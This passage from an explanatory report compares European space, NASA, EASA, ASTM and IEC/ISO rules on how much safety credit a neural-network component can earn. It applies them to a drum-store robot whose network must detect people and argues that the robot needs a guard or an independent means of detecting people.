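The European space standards, which the European Space Agency (ESA) uses, sort software into criticality categories from A to D. Software whose failure could be catastrophic is in category A. It can move to B if hardware, an operating procedure or other software would compensate for the failure, but the compensating software must itself be in category A. Adding a guard therefore lowers the main software by only one category, a much smaller reduction than ASTM F3269 can allow.

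Under the same standards, if engineers cannot stop one piece of software from causing a more critical piece to fail, both belong in the higher category. The drum-store network can give the core false information about any obstacle, so it would have to meet the core's category. A European handbook published in November 2024 gives advice on developing and qualifying machine-learning software for space but sets no requirements.

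The 2022 edition of NASA's software engineering requirements applies to safety-critical software in general. It forbids any single software event or action from starting an identified hazard. It also requires tests to show that each condition in the code can independently affect the decision it belongs to. This testing rule works well for a rule-based core, which consists largely of conditions. A neural network's code is mostly multiplication and addition, so a few test images might satisfy the rule while revealing almost nothing about what the network has learned.

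### How much credit can a learned component earn?

| Document | Status in December 2026 | Credit for a learned component |
|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508 | 2010 edition | No specific route for neural networks |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Published, no requirements | Depends on the class and usage level, with no SIL assigned |
| ISO/IEC TS 22440 | In development | Not settled |
| ASTM F3269 | 2021 edition | None needed if trusted equipment bounds it |
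| EASA Issue 02 | Final, but only guidance | Up to level C if supervised, D if unsupervised |
| EASA Issue 03 and 2025-07 | Proposals | Not settled |
| ED-324/ARP6983 | Draft | Not settled |
| European space standards | In use, with a separate advisory handbook | No separate limit, but one category lower with a compensating provision |
| NASA requirements | 2022 edition | No separate allowance |

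EASA's level C is the most definite credit in the table, and it is more generous than the advice to nuclear operators to assume that the network fails. The two positions don't directly conflict, because a development assurance level is a judgement about the quality of the work, whereas the nuclear advice concerns a probability. A level C network could satisfy EASA without anyone showing that it misses fewer than 1 person in 10,000.

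Level C would probably be too low for the drum-store robot. By analogy with the aviation scale, a collision that could kill one worker is a hazardous failure, which calls for level B if the network is the only means of detecting people. Proving the core to level A would not lower that requirement, so the developers would still need a guard or a second, independent means of detecting people.
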